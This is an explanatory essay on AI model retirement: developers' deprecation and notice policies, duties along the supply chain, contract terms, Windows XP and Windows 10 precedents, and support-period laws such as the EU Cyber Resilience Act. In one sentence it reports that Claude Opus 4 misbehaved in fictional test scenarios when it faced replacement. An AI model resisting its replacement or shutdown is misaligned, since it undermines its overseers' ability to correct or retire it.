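# Who is responsible for an AI model after its developer retires it

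## How AI models are retired and what may be owed afterwards

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a model, sell access to it and later withdraw it in favour of a newer one. A model's usual life is now 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24, according to trackers cited in *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how open-source software handles these withdrawals. By the time a model is withdrawn, companies have built products on it, hospitals and offices use those products routinely, and some private users have grown attached to the model itself. The developer still chooses the retirement date, and nobody has settled what it owes these people afterwards, or what intermediaries owe them instead.

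Developers usually retire models because they are short of computing capacity. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. It acknowledges that users lose models they value, that researchers can no longer repeat or extend their studies of those models, and that retirement brings some risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. The company has promised to preserve the weights (the trained parameters) of the models it retires. Google also cited capacity in September 2026, when it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers already using them.

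### Deprecation, retirement and end of support

Deprecation is a developer's announcement that it will retire a model, which still works in the meantime. Retirement, or shutdown, is the date on which the developer stops offering the model. End of support is the date on which the developer stops repairing a product. A laptop whose maker has stopped issuing security updates, for example, has reached end of support, but its owner can still use it.

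The gap between these dates depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers or a cloud company's, so customers have no copy and lose all access at retirement. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer can take down the download page but cannot recall existing copies, so the date that matters to people running them is the end of support, and the developer can let that date pass without announcing it.

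The companies use these words differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their policies. OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced a shutdown date, and *Deprecations*, the company's running list of withdrawals, uses "legacy" only for models that no longer receive updates. Anthropic closes a deprecated model to new customers and warns the remaining ones that it will probably be less reliable. When Google deprecated the eight-week-old Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it was already sending every request for that model to the successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the sense used above, Google had retired the model without a deprecation period.

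### From developer to user

Several companies usually stand between the people who train a model and the people who rely on it. The developer trains the model. A cloud host runs it and rents out access, often alongside models from rival developers. An integrator builds it into a product, and a deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses that product in its work. The user is the person at the screen. Sometimes a downstream modifier has also changed the model, for example by training it further on specialised data. The chain can be shorter, since many integrators buy directly from the developer.

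Each party normally deals only with those it buys from and sells to, so a retirement warning may not reach everyone who depends on the model. OpenAI emails the customers who are actively using a model that it plans to retire. If the customer is an integrator, the hospital that bought the integrator's product gets no email. Even the direct customer can miss the warning. Kim found cases in which the account belonged to a contractor, and the people running the software learned of the retirement from an error message.

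### Four ways a model can come to an end

Most often, the developer switches off a model that it hosts. It announces a retirement date, recommends a replacement and then closes the old model to new customers. Anthropic closes it on deprecation, and Google Cloud does so one month before retirement. Existing customers are meant to use the time before retirement to test the replacement and change the model's name in their software. After the retirement date, requests fail, typically with a "404" error. OpenAI also retires fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further, together with their base models. Customers can't keep using the old version as they could with an ordinary program by declining to install an update, although OpenAI does invite developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

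A developer can also redirect requests for a retired model to a newer one, so that nothing fails. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, Google has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, at the newer model's prices. The customer's software may keep receiving answers under the old name while a different model writes them. This is clearly better than an error for a recipe assistant, but it may well be worse for a product whose safety was tested with one particular model, because an error at least gets noticed.

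In the second case, a hosted model stays available but its developer stops improving it. Customers see no change on the day improvements stop and have little idea how long the model will remain available. Gemini 2.5 passed through this stage quickly. On 18 September 2026, Google limited the models to past users, stated that they were not deprecated, and said it would serve them "until further notice". It gave notice for the Pro and Flash versions 45 days later, on 2 November, and began the rerouting 29 days after that. Google also warned, in the notices that Releasebot collects, that the replacements would not accept some of the settings that customers' software had been sending, so old code might not work unless customers changed it.

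The retirement of an open-weight model is less noticeable. The developer publishes the weights, people download them, and the developer turns to its next model. Cloud hosts then drop the old one as demand falls. According to its *AI models maintenance policy*, Databricks, which hosts both open and closed models, stopped offering Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 15 February 2026 to customers who pay by the amount of text, and on 15 May to those with reserved capacity. An organisation running Llama on its own machines would have been unaffected, since its copy works as well as before, with the same flaws. If somebody discovers a new way to make the model misbehave, nobody can switch off every copy at once, and the developer has no complete list of the people it would need to tell.

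Finally, the developer may close. Its hosted models then run only as long as someone pays for the computers, and whoever winds up the company has creditors to repay. A published notice period then offers little protection. The weights might go to a buyer who does not want to offer the old model, or to nobody. A cloud host with its own copy could perhaps continue, if its licence allows. Downloaded copies of open-weight models remain usable as orphaned products, meaning products still in use whose maker has stopped supporting them or no longer exists. When a developer abandons a model but stays in business, people can still request documents from the developer or sue it.

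### What the companies promise, and what they do

The main developers publish their notice policies, and Databricks publishes one for the models it hosts.

| Company | Notice promised | Recent and coming retirements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; at least 3 for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 and o3: announced 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: announced 14 October 2026, shutdown 14 January 2027 |
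| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 3.7: announced 28 October 2025, retired 19 February 2026. Claude Haiku 3: announced 19 February 2026, retirement set for 20 April 2026 |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for general models; at least 2 weeks for previews (as summarised by Kim) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: announced 18 February 2026, shut down 1 June 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview: announced 26 February 2026, shut down 9 March 2026 |
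| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | Claude Sonnet 3.7: retired 12 April 2026. GPT-5: retirement set for 11 December 2026 |

Preview models are early versions that a developer releases for trial, and OpenAI advises against building a business on them. OpenAI may also shorten its longer notice periods if it needs to retire a model sooner for safety or legal compliance.

Developers mostly keep to these terms, sometimes to the day. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Haiku 3 and, by Kim's count, 62 days for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Some notice periods are much longer. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 just over six months, and OpenAI gave a full year for its Assistants API, a programming interface that customers could not replace just by changing a model's name.

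But developers sometimes give less notice than their policies promise. OpenAI is giving three months' notice for the two models in the table that it will shut down in January, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy promises six for generally available models. Neither resembles the specialised variants that OpenAI gives as examples of the three-month class, and it has published no reason alongside the dates. A customer on OpenAI's developer forum complained in October of a shutdown "without required notice". Google gave eleven days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, three fewer than its minimum for previews. In June 2026 it gave users of its Gemini interface fifteen days' notice that it would shut down three video models, although Google Cloud had already listed the same date for its own customers. Developers can also postpone a shutdown. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release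 notes* record that one image model's date moved from October 2026 to March 2027.

A model may have no single end date, because it can end at different times for different people. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its consumer product, on 13 February, but keep it available to business customers through the API, the interface their own software uses to send requests. This gave private users fifteen days' notice. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o from them once, at the launch of GPT-5, and brought it back after complaints.

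Hosts also set their own retirement dates. Databricks offered Claude Sonnet 3.7 for 52 days after Anthropic had retired it, but dropped Gemini 2.5 Flash two months before Google began rerouting requests for it. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported that one Google service listed 20 October 2026 and another listed no date, and could not tell whether the difference was policy or a mistake.

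Databricks also tries to make up for developers who give too little warning. If a developer gives only two weeks, Databricks redirects requests to a similar model for another two weeks so that customers get the full 30 days. It does this only when the substitute costs the same and works with the customer's existing code. This protects the customer's software from breaking, but only the customer can find out whether the substitute's answers are equally good for a particular purpose.

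### Five duties

Companies' written policies on retirement cover notice. Public guidance is somewhat broader but still general. Under item Govern 1.7 of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organisation should have procedures for decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. The item sets no notice period. It also does not divide the work between organisations, so a developer and a hospital could both follow it while each assumed that the other would test the replacement.

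Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, come closer to a division. Their guidance, written at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the NIST framework to large general models. They advise each organisation to take on those risk-management tasks for which it has enough information and capability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the chain. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but applying it to retirement requires a list of the tasks. There are at least five, and people who argue about "responsibility" for an old model often have only one or two of them in mind:

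- to keep the model running, so that those who depend on it have time to leave or need not leave at all;
- to repair it, by correcting faults in the model or in the product around it;
- to warn, both of the coming end and of any dangers that come to light later;
- to keep records, including the weights, test results and logs that an investigator would need;
- to pay for harm.

Suppose a hospital emergency department uses a triage tool. A nurse enters a patient's complaint and vital signs, and the tool suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. A small software company makes the tool, which sends each case to a model that the company rents through a cloud host. The model's developer then announces that it will retire the model in 60 days.

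Only the developer, or a host to which it has given a copy and permission, can keep the model running. The hospital has its own related duty to keep triage running. It can meet that duty without the model if its nurses still know how to sort patients by the written protocol they used before.

Repair falls largely to the software company. If the nurses notice that the tool underrates chest pain in women, the developer could train the fault out of the model, but it has little reason to do so two months before retirement. The software company can act at once by adding a rule that overrides the model in such cases. It also has the larger job of revalidating the product, which means testing it again with the replacement model to show that it is still safe for its purpose. The developer is badly placed to help because it may never have seen a triage case and may not know that a hospital is involved.

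Warnings have to pass from the developer to the host, then to the software company, the hospital and its nurses. If one of them is slow, 60 days' notice can shrink to a few days by the time it reaches the nurses. Reports of problems also have to travel back to the developer, since the nurses are the first to see the tool fail. The need to warn continues after the model is retired. If the developer discovers three months later that the old model regularly misread blood pressure, the hospital would want to know which patients to call back.

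That requires records, and no single party has them all. The hospital has the patient's file and possibly the tool's suggestion. The software company knows which instructions it gave the model and how the tool performed in tests. The developer has the weights, which are needed to run the same case through the same model again. Rerouting requests to a new model makes this harder, because unless the software company recorded the switch, the new model's answers may appear in its logs under the old model's name.

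Payment works differently from the other four. If a man with a heart attack spends two hours in the waiting room because the tool ranked him low, his family will probably turn first to the hospital, since it is the only party they have dealt with. The hospital may try to recover the money from the software company, and the software company from the developer, as far as their contracts and the law allow. A party can therefore owe compensation for a fault it could not have repaired, even if the only party that could have repaired it owes nothing.

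## The view that the developer may choose the end date if it gives notice

The simplest view is that contracts already divide these duties. A developer sells access to a model for as long as it chooses and warns customers before it stops. Customers who need more time can request and pay for an extension. After the retirement date, the developer owes them nothing more. AI companies broadly work this way today, and most software companies have for decades.

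### The case for letting developers decide

An integrator is a business that can read the terms, compare developers and build its product so that it can change models. It also knows better than the developer how much harm a retirement would do. A recipe assistant and a triage tool may send requests to the same model, and the developer often can't tell which customer could injure somebody. If the developer had to support every customer for as long as the most vulnerable one needed, the recipe company would pay, through higher prices, for a guarantee it doesn't want.

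Old models also take up computing capacity, which is the usual reason for retiring them. The cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number served, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

The replacement may also be safer. Developers learn from each release how people misuse a model and where it goes wrong, and they tend to correct these problems in the next one. Microsoft's *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365* (2025) makes a similar argument for new versions of Windows, citing a 62% drop in security incidents on new Windows 11 computers, although the figure comes from a survey that Microsoft commissioned. Newer AI models are plausibly safer on average, but a safer model could still be worse at triage. Retirement may also carry its own risk. Anthropic found that, in fictional test scenarios,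 Claude Opus 4 misbehaved when it faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object.

Perhaps the best argument for this view is that a heavier duty would keep some models from being released. A developer that had to support a model indefinitely would keep paying for it as customers left and revenue shrank, so it would release fewer models or charge more for them. Developers of open-weight models would have the most reason to stop releasing them, since they may earn nothing from a downloaded copy and would owe support to people they can't identify.

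Makers of internet-connected devices have made a related argument to legislators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 898* (2026), an analysis of a bill on device support, records their objections. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, argued that the right support period varies too much between products for a single minimum to suit them all. The Civil Justice Association of California, a business lobby, warned that parts can become unavailable years after release, leaving a maker unable to keep its promise through no fault of its own.

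These are good arguments against indefinite support, and fairly good ones against a single period for everything. They are much weaker as support for the claim that 60 days' notice is enough, because someone could accept all of them and still ask for two years.

### What customers agree to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow either side to end the agreement "at any time for convenience", but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. That is half the notice it promises elsewhere for retiring a single model. Anthropic may also suspend access if providing the service "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". Read literally, this would let it withdraw an old model because it had become expensive to run. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, and it accepts no liability for the consequences.

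The same terms cap each side's liability at "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months", with an exception for certain claims by third parties. They also exclude liability for lost profits and the "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services". The exclusion of substitution costs matters here because a retirement forces a customer to find a substitute.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives customers somewhat more. It sets a fixed term, which either side can end early only in particular circumstances, such as a serious breach or insolvency. But OpenAI may change the service during that term. If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give thirty days' notice of leaving. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, a page that tracks changes to the contract, recorded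 the same exit clause in August 2026. OpenAI does not guarantee "that defects will be corrected", so the customer has no general right to repairs even while the model is on sale. For most claims, neither side's liability can exceed what the customer paid in the preceding twelve months.

Suppose the triage company described earlier rents its model from OpenAI for $50,000 a year. If the replacement model fails the company's tests and the company loses its hospital customers, it can normally recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI, and probably much less, because the agreement also excludes lost profits. If a patient's family sues OpenAI over the triage company's application, the company must cover OpenAI's costs and damages, even though it may have far less money than OpenAI or the hospitals.

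Businesses accept such terms every day, and courts often enforce them. A more specific weakness in the argument from consent is that the customer usually agrees before anyone has set an end date. It knows how much warning it should get but not whether the model will last five months or three years, which is less than software buyers have often known.

### Windows XP and the WannaCry attack

Microsoft traditionally supported each version of Windows for about ten years, and then supplied security fixes only under "custom support" agreements. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Addresses Nation-State Attacks in Security Release* (2017) describes these agreements as fairly costly and mostly for large organisations. Support for Windows XP, launched in 2001, ended on 8 April 2014.

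The British government bought an extra year of Windows XP security updates for the whole public sector, including the National Health Service (NHS), for £5.548 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Government signs £5.5m Microsoft deal to extend Windows XP support*. Computer Weekly's *Whitehall technology chiefs vetoed new Windows XP support deal* reports that officials then negotiated a renewal, but the government's technology chiefs vetoed it to force the remaining users off XP. Departments had had seven years' warning, as the Government Digital Service pointed out in a statement in ITPro's *Gov ends £5.5m XP custom support contract*, and few AI customers will ever get notice as good.

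On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks computers and demands payment, struck more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but Windows XP users without custom support had not received it. Microsoft then gave the fix to everyone still running XP or two other old systems, which its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls a "highly unusual step". It said it wanted to protect its customers as a whole. In June it made a second exception, citing possible attacks by states.

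Microsoft set aside the end date for XP within hours of a large enough emergency. It could do this because it still had people who understood XP and, apparently, a fix already prepared for custom-support customers. An AI developer could bring back a retired model in a similar emergency only if it had kept the weights, which Anthropic has promised to do, and could find the computers to run the model.

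WannaCry is weaker evidence for long support periods than it first appears, because most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere. Hospitals had not installed Microsoft's March fix, despite alerts in March and April from NHS Digital, the service's technology body, which had no power to compel them. A defender of the contract view can fairly say that Microsoft had done its part for those machines, though patients had no say in how hospital computers were supported or updated.

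### The end of Windows 10

Microsoft launched Windows 10 in July 2015 and ended ordinary support on 14 October 2025, the date it had announced. It offered organisations further security updates at $61 per device for the first year, renewable for up to three years at rising prices. For the first time, it also offered private users an extra year of updates, which they could get by paying $30, redeeming 1,000 points from Microsoft's rewards scheme, or syncing their settings to its cloud. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* limits this extension to important security fixes and excludes technical support.

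Lawrence Klein, a Californian with two Windows 10 laptops, sued Microsoft in San Diego before the deadline (Tom's Hardware, *California man sues Microsoft for discontinuing Windows 10*). He argued that Microsoft wanted to push customers towards its AI products. According to Mealey's *Windows 10 User Says Microsoft Stopping Tech Support To Boost Its AI* (2025), he also argued that the company had failed to disclose that Windows 10 licences were temporary. In Europe, consumer groups objected to the conditions on the free updates, and Microsoft dropped the syncing requirement there. In June 2026, it gave private users everywhere a second year of updates, until 12 October 2027.

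The California Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, overstated the effect of Microsoft's decision when it told legislators that the decision had turned 400 million computers into electronic waste. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* gives a similar number for computers that can't officially upgrade to Windows 11, but counts them as still active. Their owners could keep using them.

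Microsoft kept its declared date for ordinary support but postponed the date that mattered most to private users by two years. Windows 10 still had about 26% of the desktop market when Microsoft granted the second year, which must have made the complaints hard to ignore. OpenAI also temporarily restored GPT-4o after a large number of consumers objected at once. A triage company with a dozen hospital customers has no comparable influence, although a mistake in its product could do more harm than the loss of a favourite chatbot. Public pressure can move an end date, but it depends more on how many people complain than on how much danger they are in.

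### Laws that require a date but set no length

British law applies a version of the notice view to connected devices. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, a manufacturer must publish the minimum period for which it will provide security updates, in language that a person without technical knowledge can understand. If it invites people to buy the product on its own website, the period must appear there. The manufacturer chooses the length, so one that promised only three months could comply. Buyers are supposed to respond to a short period by choosing another product.

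Buyers can take the end date into account only if they see it, and most manufacturers don't disclose it when no law requires them to. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, looked up 184 connected products for a study published in 2024. They found that nearly 89% of the manufacturers' web pages did not disclose how long software updates would last.

Several American proposals would require disclosure. Consumer Reports' *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025) supplied a template, which would require manufacturers to state how long they will provide technical support, security updates or bug fixes. New York's bill has the same name and takes much the same approach, but it stalled in the Senate Rules Committee. On 4 June, the last day of its 2026 session, the Senate passed a separate bill on repairability labels (Lane, 2026, *NY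 sends repairability labeling bill to governor*) but not this one.

California's SB 898 originally would have required at least five years' support, with notice six months before support ended and again on the day it ended. After industry objections, its author agreed to replace the five years with the period a consumer could reasonably expect, given the product's nature, price and advertising and the support periods of comparable products. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 30 votes to 8, but an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 3606* (2026), a bill filed in January, would require internet providers to replace leased devices free of charge once support ends.

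None of these measures would do much for users of a hosted model. The British law and the New York and California bills cover physical products. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A10132B* (2026) preserves an earlier draft that covered "any product" for consumers that depends on the internet, which might have included a chatbot, but legislators later inserted the word "physical". A talking toy would still qualify. Under PSTI, its maker would have to state how long the toy will get security updates, but not how long the model behind it will stay available. California's amended bill would also have let a maker shorten its promised period if another company discontinued a programming interface that the product needed and the maker could not reasonably replace it. Retiring a hosted model could fit that description well.

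A disclosure rule for AI models could simply require a developer, when it releases a model, to name a date before which it will not retire the model. Google's "earliest" shutdown dates already come close to this. The Consumer Technology Association objected to California's six-month warning because manufacturers may not know that far ahead when support will end. If so, relying on notice alone is a problem, because a company that can't foresee its own end date can't give its customers much time to prepare.

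### Risks that fall on people outside the contract

Even if every buyer can see the end date, that doesn't protect people who are affected by the model but didn't buy it. The triage company considers its own costs when it chooses a model. The man in the waiting room doesn't know which model ranked him, so he can't refuse a short support period or ask for a discount in return. Unless the company expects to pay for his injury, a cheap model with a short notice period looks like a good deal. Old routers create a similar problem, because attackers have taken them over to build botnets (networks of hijacked machines), according to Consumer Reports' *The Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Law* (2025). The attacks harm other people, and the router's owner may never notice.

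Defenders of the contract view can reply that dangerous uses need specialised contracts, which buyers already sign. OpenAI's *Service terms* apply a separate healthcare addendum to customers who send patient data through ChatGPT for Healthcare. Under Anthropic's terms for US government buyers, some conditions are the ones in force when the order starts, which should make them harder to change midway. A triage company could negotiate a guaranteed minimum life for its model, a few months in which the old and new versions run side by side, and a higher cap on liability. The developer would learn which customers really need the old model, and the recipe company would not have to subsidise them.

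This is a reasonable answer for large buyers. The healthcare addendum is poor evidence for it, since it deals with patient data and doesn't specify how long a model will stay available. The Windows XP deal is much better evidence, because one purchaser covered every public hospital in the country for a year at a modest price. But the same purchaser could decide to stop, and when it did, hospitals still using XP lost their cover, whatever their patients might have preferred. The fee paid for Microsoft's work on security fixes, and setting it didn't require anyone to estimate the harm from cancelled operations.

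A specialised contract protects outsiders only if the buyer has a reason to treat their injuries as its own loss. The triage company would have that reason if it were liable to patients, or if a regulator refused to approve the tool without a support agreement. Either would make the company willing to pay for a longer period, but both come from outside the contract. Some small companies would then be unable to buy the terms they needed from any developer. Those companies probably should not be selling triage tools that depend on a model its developer can withdraw in 60 days.

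## The view that the law should set a minimum support period

A specialised contract helps only buyers who know to ask for one and can pay for it. Supporters of a legal minimum want the law to guarantee every buyer repairs for a set number of years, whatever the contract says. The European Union has enacted such a minimum for software and connected devices, but it covers only security flaws and excludes most hosted AI models.

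### The case for a floor

Suppose a hospital wants a program that turns doctors' dictation into letters. Before buying, it can dictate fifty letters and count the mistakes, but it can't test whether the manufacturer will still have engineers repairing the program in four years. A manufacturer that budgets for five years of repairs has to charge more than a rival that budgets for one, yet the two programs look the same at the time of sale. If buyers won't pay more for longer support, the manufacturer offering it loses sales and has a reason to cut it. A published end date, which British law requires for devices, lets buyers see the difference. A legal minimum support period goes further by making every competitor bear the same minimum cost.

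The other argument is that people outside the contract bear much of the harm. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), attackers can use even a minor product to enter a network and then move to more important machines. An unsupported dictation program could therefore expose patient records on another computer.

Both arguments are strongest for products that people can keep using after the manufacturer stops maintaining them. They are weaker for hosted models, because nobody can use one after it is retired, and until then the developer can repair it for all customers at once. Customers of hosted models mostly need more time to move to a replacement, and a minimum repair period gives them that only if the law also requires the developer to keep the model running.

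### How a manufacturer sets the support period

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which roughly means software or hardware that connects to a device or network. The manufacturer chooses the support period, but Article 13 sets rules for how to choose it. Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) reproduces the article with parts of the preamble.

Suppose the dictation program runs on the hospital's own computers and contains a speech model. The manufacturer starts by estimating how long hospitals will use the program. The manufacturer must consider what users can reasonably expect, the program's nature and purpose, and any EU law on the lifetime of such products. It may also consider how long competitors support similar programs, whether the operating system will remain available, how long suppliers will support the main components, and official guidance.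 It must weigh these factors proportionately.

If hospitals will probably use the program for seven years, five years of support may be too short. The European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 treats five years as a minimum, not the default, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The manufacturer doesn't necessarily have to promise all seven years, however. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), written by Commission staff, explain that when expected use exceeds five years, the support period need not match it. If hospitals will use the program for only three years, the support period is three years and the other factors no longer matter. The Act's preamble gives the example of a contact-tracing app needed only during a pandemic.

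The manufacturer records the information behind its choice in its technical documentation, which it must keep for at least ten years and show to regulators on request. When it sells the program, it must state the month and year support will end. It must also display a notice to users when that date arrives, if this is technically feasible for the product.

Until then, the manufacturer must deal with security flaws in the whole program, including parts it bought from others. It must provide updates for free, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. Microsoft's $61 charge for an extra year of Windows 10 updates would therefore be lawful only after the support period. Depending on the risk, the European Commission's staff accept a temporary workaround or instructions for disabling a feature instead of a patch. This flexibility suits AI, since a manufacturer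 may be able to block an attack with a filter around the model faster than it can retrain the model.

Each security update must remain available for ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. A hospital that reinstalls the program in its eighth year can still obtain a fix released in the fourth, but it has no right to a new fix for a flaw discovered in the eighth.

If manufacturers choose support periods that are too short, the Commission can set a minimum for a whole product category. To do this, it needs data from the national authorities, whose joint group will publish average support periods by product type. Manufacturers risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Wikipedia's article *Cyber Resilience Act*.

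The Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved the guidance in July but still had to adopt it formally once translations were ready, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA* (2026), an independent guide for companies from cyberresilienceact.eu.

### After support ends, or the company closes

Manufacturers must report some attacks even after they stop repairing a product. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn its national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and it must also inform the affected users. The July guidance confirms that this duty continues after the support period, according to the law firm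 Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

A hospital still using the dictation program in its ninth year should therefore hear about an attack, although it may get no repair. The reporting duty starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, and it doesn't require the manufacturer to look for attacks on old products. The manufacturer might also be unable to explain the attack. The European Commission's staff acknowledge that companies may no longer have the tools to run very old software, or the employees who understood it. An AI company that had deleted a model's weights would have the same difficulty.

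If a manufacturer is about to close and so can no longer comply with the Act, Article 13 requires it to tell regulators before it closes and to tell users as far as possible, by any means available. The Act sets no notice period, so a warning the day before might be enough. This is still more than most customers of a failing AI company could demand today, but it doesn't give them a repair or a successor.

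The preamble suggests that manufacturers consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that agrees to keep fixing flaws. A contract can stop that company from publishing the code. Manufacturers are free to ignore the suggestion, and source code alone would be of limited use for an AI product, because the new company would also need the model's weights and probably its tests.

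### Repairing only the latest version

A company that released a substantially new version every six months would have about ten versions to repair after five years. The Act lets the company repair only the latest version if users of earlier ones can switch to it free of charge and without "additional costs" to adjust their surrounding hardware and software. The company must still operate a system for receiving and sharing reports of flaws in the older versions.

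Every version needs its own declared support period, but this exception can make the declared date misleading. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) accepted that earlier versions might have a shorter "effective support period". A hospital could buy the dictation program in January with five years of declared support, then find in July that it must install a new version to get any more fixes.

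The final guidance, as Lewis Silkin quotes it, describes "additional costs" as burdens beyond what users can normally expect from software updates, such as having to buy new hardware or replace infrastructure. The security company Schutzwerk advises manufacturers in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) that ordinary testing and configuration don't count. Moving from Windows 10 to Windows 11 would involve additional costs for anyone whose computer is too old to run Windows 11.

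Whether a replacement AI model would pass depends on the details. Suppose the dictation company retrains its speech model and offers it as a new version of the program.

The new model must first count as a version of the same product. A retrained speech model that does the same job probably would. A general assistant that also transcribes speech might not, because the guidance treats variants with different components or functions as distinct products, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

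The new version must also be free for the hospital. If the hospital has to pay for a new licence, the company must keep repairing the old version. The hardware condition could be harder to meet, because newer models are often larger. If the hospital has to buy new computers because the new model doesn't fit in the memory of its current ones, the exception doesn't apply.

Revalidation is the difficult case, because the hospital needs to know that the new model transcribes drug names and doses at least as accurately as the old one, including from doctors with strong accents. After an ordinary update, the hospital might check that the program opens and saves letters correctly, but a new model can change any word in any letter. The hospital could reasonably argue that weeks of checking go beyond what users normally expect. The company could answer that Article 13 counts only the costs of adjusting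 the surrounding hardware and software, and that checking the model's accuracy doesn't involve adjusting either.

The company probably has the better argument on the wording. It could then stop repairing the model the hospital had tested and offer one the hospital hadn't. The hospital would have to choose between keeping a model with a flaw that attackers may know about and switching to one whose errors nobody has yet found. This is a serious weakness in the exception for safety-relevant systems. The Commission could reduce it by counting substantial revalidation as an additional cost, perhaps in the further guidance it has said it may issue on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

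A manufacturer can often avoid the problem by leaving the model unchanged. The Act already requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. If an attacker can take over the dictation program through a badly written file reader, the manufacturer can replace the file reader and keep the same speech model.

### Which AI products the Act covers

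The guidance distinguishes software that users run themselves from "software that executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" (quoted by Lewis Silkin). Being accessible to users does not by itself make the second kind a product.

| AI product | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Dictation program installed on the hospital's computers | Yes |
| Camera or toy with a model inside it | Yes, if it connects to a device or network |
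| AI company's phone app that relies on the company's own hosted model | Yes, apparently including the hosted processing that the app needs |
| The same hosted model, used only through a browser | Generally no |
| Hosted model that businesses rent through an API | Not by itself |
| Open-source model that its developer gives away and doesn't monetise | Generally no |

The phone app is covered by a rule on remote processing, which Schutzwerk says has three conditions: the processing happens at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or took responsibility for its design. In February, DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) described the test as being about a product's core functionality, but the July guidance counts any function. A chat app can do very little without its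 model, so an AI company that makes both would seem to meet all three conditions. Someone who uses the same model in a browser would not get this protection, which is hard to justify from the user's point of view.

Even for the app, the Act would require the company to keep the hosted processing secure, but not to keep a particular model available. The company could replace the model behind the app every six months and still comply. The Act wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT at fifteen days' notice.

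If a toy company rents a general-purpose model from an AI developer, the model is probably not part of the toy under the remote-processing rule, because the toy company didn't design it. The company must still assess the risks of depending on the model, and it remains responsible for the toy's security. According to CMS's *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*, whether a business adds AI to its product through a commercial API or an open-source model has little effect on the legal position.

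The legal minimum can thus apply to the integrator but not the developer. An integrator may have to support its product for at least five years while the developer of the model inside it promises 60 days' notice before retiring it. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a built-in open-weight model that its developer no longer supports, the European Commission's staff expect the integrator to find another remedy, such as replacing the model or writing its own patch. This gives integrators a reason to demand longer commitments from developers or to choose models they can keep a copy of.

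Developers of open-source models have fewer duties. The Act covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially, for example by charging for it or using it to make money from other services. A developer that publishes a model as a component for others to build into their products must comply in full only if it monetises that component. Releasing new versions regularly doesn't make the activity commercial. The Act calls organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use "stewards", and gives them lighter duties. According to Orrick, a company that sells a paid version and gives away a free one is a steward of the free version.

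Many open-weight models may not qualify for this treatment, because the Act's definition requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. A developer that publishes weights but forbids some uses would not meet that definition. It would then have to argue that it wasn't supplying the model commercially, which would be difficult if the model helped it sell cloud services. A file of weights alone may not count as software, since the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses.

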